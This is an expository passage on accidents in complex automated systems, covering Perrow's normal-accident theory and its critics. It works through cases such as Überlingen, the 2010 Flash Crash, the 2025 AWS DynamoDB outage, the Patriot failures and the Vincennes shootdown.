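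A record that driver assistance was "engaged" does not establish that it caused the crash. In its poor-visibility investigation, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it, even if the driver took control ten seconds before impact. To distinguish that case from one in which the car steered into danger by itself, investigators need second-by-second records of pedal use, steering and braking. The public reports on the two stopped cars show that driver assistance was on and that the speed was zero, but not why the cars had stopped.

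## Interactions between parts that each work as designed

Investigators traced the car's speed in the Katy crash to one pedal. In some accidents, they find no single part that explains what happened, or only parts with trivial faults. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979.

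At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed, so the operators believed it was shut. Another instrument made it appear that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The stuck valve alone was a minor problem that the plant was equipped to handle.

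### Perrow's theory

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow describes technologies by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in many ways that are unplanned, hidden or hard to follow. The opposite is a linear system such as an assembly line, where each station affects the next and everybody can see where the line has stopped. A tightly coupled system has little slack in time or resources between one event and the next, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A university is loosely coupled, because if a lecturer falls ill the class can meet next week.

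Perrow placed whole industries on a grid with these two properties as its axes.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, post offices | Universities, research firms, mining |

Perrow expected normal accidents, which he also called system accidents, in the top right corner. According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of his book, they differ from ordinary component failures in that the designers did not anticipate how the failures would interact. Complexity produces the unexpected combination, and tight coupling prevents the operators from working it out in time. Perrow used "normal" to mean inherent rather than frequent, as dying is normal for people although each person dies only once.

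The usual remedy is to add safety devices, but each device is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, the Fermi reactor in Michigan partly melted after a piece of zirconium came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that the builders had installed the zirconium as an extra safety feature. Backups can also lead people to take more risks. Managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986 partly because each joint in its booster rockets had a second rubber seal. The cold affected both seals, and both failed.

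Perrow argued that better management would not solve the problem either, because tight coupling and complexity need opposite kinds of organisation. A tightly coupled system leaves no time for discussion, so everyone must carry out a response prepared centrally. In a complex system, the people closest to the equipment are the first to see unplanned events, and they need the freedom to depart from the plan. An organisation that runs a system with both properties can't fully meet both needs. Perrow therefore concluded that society should abandon some technologies, and in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents* he still included existing nuclear power plants among them.

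### Counting the links

The number of possible links between parts grows much faster than the number of parts, because n parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. An accident can also require three parts to interact, and the number of possible groups of three grows faster still.

| Parts | Possible pairs | Possible groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

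An engineer who checked one pair of parts an hour would need about a week to check every pair among ten parts, and about 250 working years for 1,000 parts. This is why nobody checks every combination in a large system. But the number of possible pairs is a poor measure of danger, because most pairs in a real system have no connection, and designers can keep it that way. If they divide 100 parts into ten groups of ten, and let each group deal with the others through only one of its members, there are 450 pairs inside the groups and 45 between them. The total is 495, a tenth of the 4,950 pairs possible without the grouping.

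The number of links between parts also doesn't measure how much harm each link can cause. Thousands of people at a university influence each other in unplanned ways without causing an explosion. The collision over Überlingen involved two crews and a controller, so only three pairs could interact.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. They were a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

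Both aircraft had TCAS II, the collision warning system whose vast number of states Leveson had modelled. The units on nearby aircraft exchange signals and calculate the time until the aircraft will be closest. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, at that altitude a unit gives a traffic warning 48 seconds before that point and an instruction 35 seconds before it. The two units coordinate their instructions, so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". The designers expected crews to respond within five seconds, without asking a controller.

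| Time (UTC) | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS: "traffic" | TCAS: "traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Orders the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet | The crew start to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | | TCAS: "climb". They keep descending | TCAS: "descend". The captain obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the order | They confirm it | |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | At another screen, does not hear the Boeing | | The crew report a TCAS descent |
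| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. One of the Tupolev's pilots had pointed out twice that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and another had answered that the controller was guiding them down.

Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found no sign of a malfunction in either TCAS unit (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). The aircraft would have passed at a safe distance if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller's order would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed at its altitude while the Tupolev descended below it. In combination, TCAS and the controller's order brought the aircraft to the same height.

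TCAS could reverse its instructions when a crew did the opposite of what it advised. Its designers allowed this only under strict conditions, because frequent reversals would have made pilots distrust the system. One condition was that the aircraft had already changed places vertically by more than 100 feet. Because both aircraft were descending, this condition was not met. Engineers had developed a change to this logic before the accident. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the change would have produced a reversal, and enough separation if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

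The conflicting instructions explain the last 40 seconds but not why the aircraft were so close. The controller would have had to give the order a minute earlier to keep them the required distance apart. He was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a habit the company's managers had tolerated for years, and he was moving between two screens to deal with a delayed arrival at a nearby airport. Technicians had switched off the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their radar and tried to phone him eleven times.

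It is also unclear how far the Tupolev's crew acted as their organisation intended. FAA reports that each crew followed the procedures it had learned. The Tupolev's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but another passage prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The crew had a few seconds to choose between these contradictory rules.

A clear rule on whether to follow TCAS or the controller could have been written before the Überlingen accident. In January 2001, a controller in Japan told a Boeing 747 to descend just before its TCAS issued an advisory to climb. The crew followed the controller, the other aircraft descended following its own TCAS advisory, and the two nearly collided. Japan published its recommendations to ICAO a few weeks after the Überlingen accident. ICAO then strengthened its procedures to require pilots, from November 2003,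 to follow TCAS and never manoeuvre against it. A new version of the software, released in 2008, lets TCAS reverse its advisories in more situations.

The rule has not entirely removed the problem. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* examines an incident on 10 June 2011 in which an Airbus A319 and a small business jet came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other over Switzerland. One crew had begun to follow TCAS but then obeyed the controller instead.

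### The Flash Crash, 2010

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. US share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon because of worries about European debt. They then fell another 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in market value.

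Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September. Their account starts at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect its shareholdings against a fall. In the passage TraderPlanet quotes, the regulators describe a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

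Volume was a proxy for demand. When many contracts change hands, there are usually many buyers, so a large seller can trade faster without disturbing the price. But high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, had bought some of the contracts and were trading them back and forth among themselves. This increased the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, so the program sold faster just as real demand was falling.

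A simplified calculation shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose that other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and that the fast traders resell each contract from the program k times. If the program sells s contracts a minute, the total volume is 10,000 + (1 + k)s. The program's next sale is 9% of that, so its rate settles where

**s = 900 / (1 − 0.09(1 + k))**

With no reselling, the program's sales settle at 989 contracts a minute. They settle at 1,636 if the traders resell each contract four times, and at 9,000 if they resell it nine times. Above about ten times, the program sells more every minute until something stops it. Each rule in this calculation is reasonable on its own, and sales can escalate without the traders knowing about the program or the program being designed to detect them.

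The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. By then, offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-Minis trade, stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. In Perrow's terms, the pause loosened the coupling between the market's parts enough for it to recover.

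Other safeguards made things worse. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares held back because sudden price moves had triggered safety limits in their own systems. Each firm was sensibly protecting itself from bad data or large losses. Because so many held back at once, some orders could only be matched with token offers that nobody had expected to use, and shares traded for a penny or for $100,000.

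People disputed this explanation from the start. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the regulators had not convinced everyone in the business and that the circular trading might be a "red herring". The sell program can't explain everything, since it sold its remaining 40,000 contracts while prices were recovering. Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, accepts that the surge in volume sped up the sale and probably increased its effect on prices, but argues that the high-frequency traders held too few contracts to have caused or prevented the crash. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the E-Mini market. He had placed large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year. People still dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash.

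If Sarao contributed to the crash, part of the cause was a person deceiving other people's programs, which the regulators' first account missed. The feedback would still have made the fall steeper. After the crash, the SEC introduced trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far too quickly. Exchanges now use several such controls. Databento's *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025) describes one, on the exchange where E-Minis trade, that temporarily takes a contract out of normal trading when its price moves too fast.

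### Amazon Web Services, 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, the address of one of its main databases, DynamoDB, in the Northern Virginia region disappeared from the Domain Name System (DNS). Programs use DNS to turn a name into the numerical addresses of machines. The database was still working, but no program could make a new connection to it.

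AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how the address was lost. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, each pick up the latest plan and write it into DNS. They work independently so that the others can carry on if one fails. On that night, two of them acted in an unlucky order:

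1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, which it was, and began to write it. Unusual delays held it up.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly wrote one of these to every address.
3. The second Enactor started its clean-up, which deletes plans that are much older than the one it has just written.
4. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by now, and the program did not repeat it.
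5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in use. This left the address empty, and in a state that no Enactor could repair.

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. Such faults are hard to find by testing because there are so many possible orders. Two processes of three steps each can interleave in 20 ways, and two processes of ten steps each in 184,756. Both the check and the clean-up were there for safety, and each did what its designers had specified. This race could not have happened with only one Enactor, which supports Perrow's view of backups, but the system would then have had no backup when that Enactor broke.

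Engineers restored the address records by 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again by 2:40. The overall disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., so more than eleven of its fourteen and a half hours came after the original problem was over.

Much of the remaining trouble came from recovery systems. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to all of them at once. This took so long that the connections timed out before it finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted the computers running the software. Automatic health checks then tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, marked some healthy ones as faulty and took them out of service. In the morning, engineers turned off the automatic response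 to these checks, which returned the healthy machines to service.

For the first three hours, customers couldn't report the problem because AWS's support site locked out legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account-checking system if that system didn't respond, but this time it responded with wrong information. Outside Amazon, the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

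AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition and add protection against wrong plans. It also promised further tests of the recovery software and a way to slow incoming work when queues grow long, both of which deal with the slow recovery. A third promised change, a limit on how much capacity the health checks can remove at once, loosens the coupling much as the pause did in Chicago.

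### Organisations that rarely fail

If Perrow is right, organisations in the top right corner of his grid should eventually have serious accidents however well they are run. In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began to study US air traffic control, electricity grids and two aircraft carriers, which seemed to contradict his prediction. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, describes the researchers' interest in organisations for which "the first error was the last trial", and which therefore could not learn by trial and error.

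They called these high-reliability organisations, and found that their members put safety first, trained constantly, looked for small signs of trouble and checked each other's work. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches a landing aircraft. La Porte and Paula Consolini also found an answer to Perrow's dilemma about central and local control. The Navy has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can stop a landing. In their account, authority passes to the people with the relevant knowledge when the pace increases and returns to the hierarchy when it slows.

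The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, since the weapons had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan found a long series of near misses, several of which involved safety measures. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin triggered the signal for war instead, and pilots headed for the runway in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them before they took off.

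Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that the same near misses can support either side, because they may be evidence of luck or of effective defences. The officer in Wisconsin could count as luck or as a last barrier that worked, and neither theory had specified in advance which it would be.

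### Leveson's objections to both sides

Leveson and colleagues argue that the Berkeley researchers did not really refute Perrow, because the systems they studied were loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors with few connections between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. A sailor can stop a landing without knowing what is happening elsewhere, since stopping it is almost always safe. But at a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from another runway.

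La Porte and Consolini wrote that these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work. That is rarely true of a new technology. Because the researchers chose organisations with good records, they could not tell whether less successful ones had the same habits. Dulac and colleagues add that landing on an aircraft carrier has a relatively high accident rate.

The air traffic control system involved in the Überlingen collision had plenty of slack on an ordinary night, but lost most of it when one controller was resting, the phones were off and the aircraft had come too close. Coupling can therefore change within an hour, which makes it hard to assign one level of it to a whole industry.

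Perrow's grid has the same weakness because it treats every design in an industry as equally complex and tightly coupled, although spacecraft designers, for example, often choose conservative, loosely coupled designs. Leveson and colleagues also find that the grid predicts accident rates poorly. It places airliners in the most dangerous corner, although they have very few accidents for the amount they fly, and mining in a safer one, although it has killed a great many people. Their example of chemical plants and refineries is less convincing, because they count these as manufacturing, which Perrow considered low-risk, when he had actually placed chemical plants next to nuclear ones.

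Their more basic objection is that complexity affects how likely an accident is but not how bad it will be. A teddy bear factory may have a complicated process, but it contains nothing that could poison a town. A fair comparison would use two designs with the same hazard.

Critics say Perrow and the Berkeley researchers both confused reliability with safety. Perrow defined an accident as a kind of failure, and the Berkeley researchers assumed that an organisation is safe if everybody in it performs reliably. Chernobyl-type nuclear plants had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures. If accidents come only from failures, the obvious defence is a backup, and Perrow showed convincingly that backups have limits. But engineers can also remove a hazardous material, simplify a design, separate its parts or add an interlock that blocks a dangerous action. Several of these measures make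 a system less complex. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident to reduce the harm, since lifeboats work whatever caused the ship to sink.

This is a strong reply to Perrow's claim that every safety measure adds complexity. The fixes after the three accidents partly support the reply. Telling pilots always to follow TCAS simplified the system by removing a choice, and it added no equipment. But the trading pauses and the protections that AWS promised are new automatic mechanisms, which may have interactions of their own.

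### Whether the theory can be refuted

A low accident rate does not contradict Perrow, because he said that normal accidents are inevitable, not that they are common. But this makes the claim very weak, because it leaves open the accident rate, which is what matters to somebody deciding whether to build a system. If a system has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − 0.999<sup>T</sup>, which is about 10% over a century, 63% over 1,000 years and close to certainty in the very long run. The same is true of a dam, or of anything else whose yearly risk stays above zero.

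Perrow himself admitted, in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, that he may have judged an industry's complexity partly from how many system accidents it had. If so, the grid would almost certainly match the accidents, because he had partly used them to place industries on it. He wrote that a proper test would need more rigorous definitions and systems that he had not already examined.

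He later narrowed the definition. In The Montreal Review he writes that a normal accident happens although "everyone tries very hard to play safe", and that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was one. The term then covers only accidents that good management could not have prevented, so an accident stops counting as evidence for his theory whenever investigators find bad management, which they usually do. Überlingen would not count, because managers had accepted a single controller at night. The AWS outage comes closer, but the only detailed account of it is the company's own, and a company has little reason to describe its managers' mistakes.

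One version of Perrow's theory can be tested. It predicts that, of two designs with the same hazard and equally careful management, the more complex and tightly coupled one will have more accidents from unexpected interactions. Researchers would have to score the designs for complexity and coupling before looking at their accident records. If the scores did not predict the accidents, the theory would be wrong, and redefining its terms could not easily save it.

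Even a positive result would not show that such accidents are unavoidable. After Überlingen, regulators addressed the dangerous combination with a new rule, and aircraft continued to use TCAS. The near-collision over Switzerland in 2011 came from the same combination, nearly eight years after the rule took effect, whereas Perrow's supporters would expect the next accident to come from a combination that nobody had thought of.

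## Military automation: air defence and warships

The crew of an air defence battery has to decide whether an object on a radar screen is an enemy or a friend, usually without seeing it. The time they have depends on the object's speed. A Scud, the ballistic missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, covers 20 miles in about 19 seconds. An aircraft at twice the speed of sound takes 48 seconds, and the airliner that the US warship Vincennes shot down in 1988 would have taken three to four minutes. A crew with less time must leave more of the decision to the machine.

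### Who decides what

The US Army's Patriot, a mobile battery of radar, computers and missile launchers, has two modes for dividing this work. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has followed the system for more than 35 years, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

| Step | The machine | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the object | Detects and classifies it | Add information from outside |
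| Judge whether it is a valid target | Supplies its classification | Apply the rules of engagement |
| Fire, in semi-automatic mode | Waits for permission | Must authorise the shot |
| Fire, in automatic mode | Fires by itself | Must step in to prevent the shot |
| After launch | The missile steers to the target | Can still abort it |

A crew that is confused or slow will therefore hold its fire in semi-automatic mode and let the missile go in automatic mode.

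Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s US system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, busier airspace, where a wrong classification is much more likely. Hawley found in early studies that the mode's rules were too "brittle" to handle ambiguous cases, and when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode. But crews cannot intercept a Scud manually in the time available, so they switched to automatic in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the Army trusted the mode far too much after the war.

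### Dhahran, 1991: a tenth of a second

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a US barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that it killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97, and that no Patriot fired at it. The battalion's commander was watching on a monitor in his bunker. According to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), he grew worried when the Scud was about 20 miles from the air base and he had less than 20 seconds left.

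The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). Patriot's radar first searches the whole beam. When it detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next, and the system looks only in a window around that position, called the range gate. If the object is there, the system confirms it as a Scud and tracks it. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time.

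The computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number, and had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary notation can't express a tenth exactly, just as decimal notation can't express a third:

**0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011…**, with the group 0011 repeating forever

The computer's registers held 24 bits, so it had to cut the number off. The GAO's figures fit a cut after 23 binary places, which gives 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608, or about 0.0999999046. The clock therefore lost about 0.0000000954 seconds with every tick. After 100 hours, or 3,600,000 ticks, the loss came to

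**3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds**

The last two columns of the table are the GAO's.

| Hours of operation | Ticks | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the Scud would be outside the window, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. (The distances imply a speed of 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that the GAO gives for a Scud, the last shift would be about 575 metres. The clock error was five times the tolerable one in either case.)

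The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that the timing errors did not cancel because programmers had put a more precise time conversion into some parts of the software and left the old one in others. If the clock had been equally slow in every calculation, it would have done little harm, because the prediction depends on the interval between two times.

The designers had expected Patriot to fight aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours, and each restart set the clock back to zero. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place. This specification error rested on a wrong assumption about the environment, but the Army had found it two weeks before the attack. On 11 February Israel supplied data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot loses its target at a 50% shift, so simple proportion gives a limit of 20 hours. Army officials did not do that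 calculation because they assumed nobody else ran a battery for that long.

Army officials corrected the Patriot software and released the new version on 16 February 1991. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. A restart takes 60 to 90 seconds, so an instruction to restart every eight hours could have protected the barracks without new software.

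### Two friendly aircraft, 2003

The automation failed to fire at Dhahran. Twelve years later, on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery mistakenly shot down a British Tornado during the invasion of Iraq, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the battery to defend itself.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found several reasons why nobody corrected the mistake. The rule for recognising such missiles was very broad because it had to cover many types, and the Tornado's descent towards its base matched the rule. Friendly aircraft carry identification friend or foe equipment, which answers a coded radio signal, but the Tornado's did not answer, probably because it had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied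 on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poorer picture of the airspace than they should have. They had trained mainly on standard threats and had about a minute to decide.

Commanders wanted a second look before any further shots, so they had the launchers put on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. On 2 April, interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but because the computers were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In Hawley's account, the missile's own radar, which it used for the last part of its flight, had searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the aircraft instead.

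The battery fired because of mode confusion across two locations, although to an observer it would have seemed to fire without an order. Under the standby procedure, which was a safety measure, an order that sounded like preparation made the battery fire.

Hawley counts these two among 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles. That is a terrible proportion, but a system can produce one like it without being very inaccurate. Suppose that a battery meets 10 enemy missiles and 10,000 friendly flights, recognises every missile, and mistakes one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile. It correctly identifies 99.98% of the friendly flights but still fires at two of them, which make up a sixth of its targets. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, the crew has to check the rare alarm, and must do so within a minute, after hours when nothing happened.

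### Hawley's explanation

General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence school, described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In 2004 he asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be alert at the right moment. Hawley answered that people are very bad at this, much as Bainbridge had argued, and that the Army should not have relied on it.

Hawley blames the Army's choices more than the crews. After 1991 the Army gave operators less training and staffed the batteries with less experienced people, on the theory that an automated system needs less skill. Training consisted largely of rote drills and taught crews to trust the computer without question. In Hawley's view, a badly trained crew turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one, because its members have no basis for overruling the machine. An Army board wanted to reprimand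 the officer who gave the order on 2 April because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the officer had acted as the Army had trained him to.

Hawley had a stake in this conclusion because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. But a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley himself claims only that researchers can predict well what kinds of error people will make with a system, but can hardly predict when or how often.

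The Army later added checks before firing and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He supports keeping the automatic mode because a crew facing many ballistic missiles at once would be overwhelmed without it.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

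A crew can also make a mistake when the computer's information is correct. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system could track many targets at once and carry out every step through to firing automatically, but the captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire.

Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iran's air force also used. The airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer warnings. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff calculated that Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. He gave this estimate in his endorsement of the Navy's investigation, Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

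In that time Rogers received two false reports. The first identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter, because an operator had picked up a military identification code that the airliner was not sending. The code may have come from another aircraft on the ground at the airport. The operator had pointed his equipment there, and it would not follow the airliner unless he moved the setting by hand.

The second report was that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. Aegis had recorded it climbing, and it was above 13,000 feet when Rogers fired. Reports of a descent began only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision, and the investigators could not explain them. The display showed altitude as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different moments during a battle. They may also have mistaken the decreasing distance to the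 aircraft for its altitude. In another reconstruction, the error came from a change of track number. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new number, and its old one had passed to a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land. Anyone who asked for the old number would have got the altitude of that descending aircraft.

In his endorsement, the chairman concluded that Aegis performed as designed and recommended that its display show whether an aircraft is "ascending" or "descending". He also argued that the altitude probably wasn't decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. If so, a better display would have removed the error but might not have saved the airliner. However, the chairman was judging his own forces, and he put the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight.

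### Scharre: damage before anyone can step in

In the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, people had a chance to stop the shot. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) examines what could happen without that chance. It compares weapons by their damage potential, the harm a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it. Damage potential depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is, how fast it works, how much ammunition it has and how long people need to react.

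A hypothetical weapon starts to mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones. It carries 16 missiles and can fire one every ten seconds. A software fault would be present in every copy of the weapon, so the table also gives the total for 50 of them.

| Type of control | What stops the weapon | Wrong shots, one weapon | Wrong shots, 50 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator approves one wrong shot, sees the result and refuses the next | 1 | 50 |
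| Supervised | The operator needs 25 seconds after the first shot to halt it | 3 | 150 |
| Fully autonomous | It runs out of missiles | 16 | 800 |

Human supervision can work even if the operator is no better than the machine at recognising targets, as long as the operator makes different mistakes from the software and notices when something has gone wrong. Scharre accepts that a human may fail to prevent the first bad shot, and that supervision is an illusion if the machine acts much faster than its supervisor can.

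According to Scharre, a wrong rule, a malfunction, a hacker or an unexpected situation could cause weapons to attack one friendly target after another. This would look like a revolt even if the weapons had no goals. He thinks better design and testing can make such failures rarer, but he expects some normal accidents whatever the designers do, because the systems are complex and tightly coupled.

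The argument is based on how such weapons would work, since nothing like the case in the bottom row of the table has happened. The 2003 cases only partly support it. People stepped in after the Tornado was shot down, but their change of procedure contributed to the next shootdown. The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, and there were no more shootdowns. This worked, but it came ten days after the first death and, as Hawley points out, practically took Patriot out of the war.

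### Ding: look at how the software was bought

Scharre has described the Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disagrees in *Machine Failing*. Perrow's theory is about interactions that nobody foresaw, but Ding argues that people knew about most of these problems years earlier and that the military's way of buying software kept them from being fixed.

The US military has mostly used the waterfall model. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers or sailors try it near the end. According to Ding, this leads to accidents in three ways. Contractors design confusing displays because they don't know the work. They don't learn how people will really use the system, as with the batteries that ran for days at Dhahran. And by the time users report a danger, changing the design costs too much.

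His best evidence concerns Aegis. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, asked for an indicator of rising or falling altitude. He recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. The Navy reviewed the requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Government auditors also criticised the tests of Aegis as unrealistic. Their report came out three weeks after the shootdown, but they had finished their interviews months before the shootdown, which limits the risk of hindsight. The Navy's 153-page investigation report doesn't mention RCA, though it mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times.

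Ding cites a Pentagon advisory panel's finding that Patriot's poor identification of friendly aircraft had already shown up in training exercises. The panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Testers had also seen Patriot mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but crews did not train for this. The false track behind the F/A-18's loss arose when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft. Ding concedes that this fits Perrow's theory better.

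In 2017 the destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The ship's touch-screen controls let several stations take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station had it. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists when it modernised the controls. After the collision, sailors told the Navy that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

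Ding contrasts this with the Kabul airlift of 2021. An Air Force software team called Kessel Run had developed the airlift's planning program in short cycles with its users. When the program began to fail because there were so many flights, the team repaired it within 12 hours.

One success over 17 days is weak evidence, as Ding partly admits, and a fault in a flight schedule is less dangerous than one in a missile battery. A bigger problem with the comparison is that if most US military software came from the waterfall model, so did the systems that had no accidents. To show that the model raises the risk, researchers would have to compare similar systems that the military bought in different ways.

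Dhahran fits the theory less well than Ding thinks. He writes that a better organisation could not have prevented it. But the Patriot office corrected the software five days after it got the Israeli data and updated Patriot six times during the conflict, which is unlike a waterfall development process. The correction then took ten days to reach the battery, and the warning left out the one number the crew needed. Both were organisational failures that the people involved could have fixed quickly.

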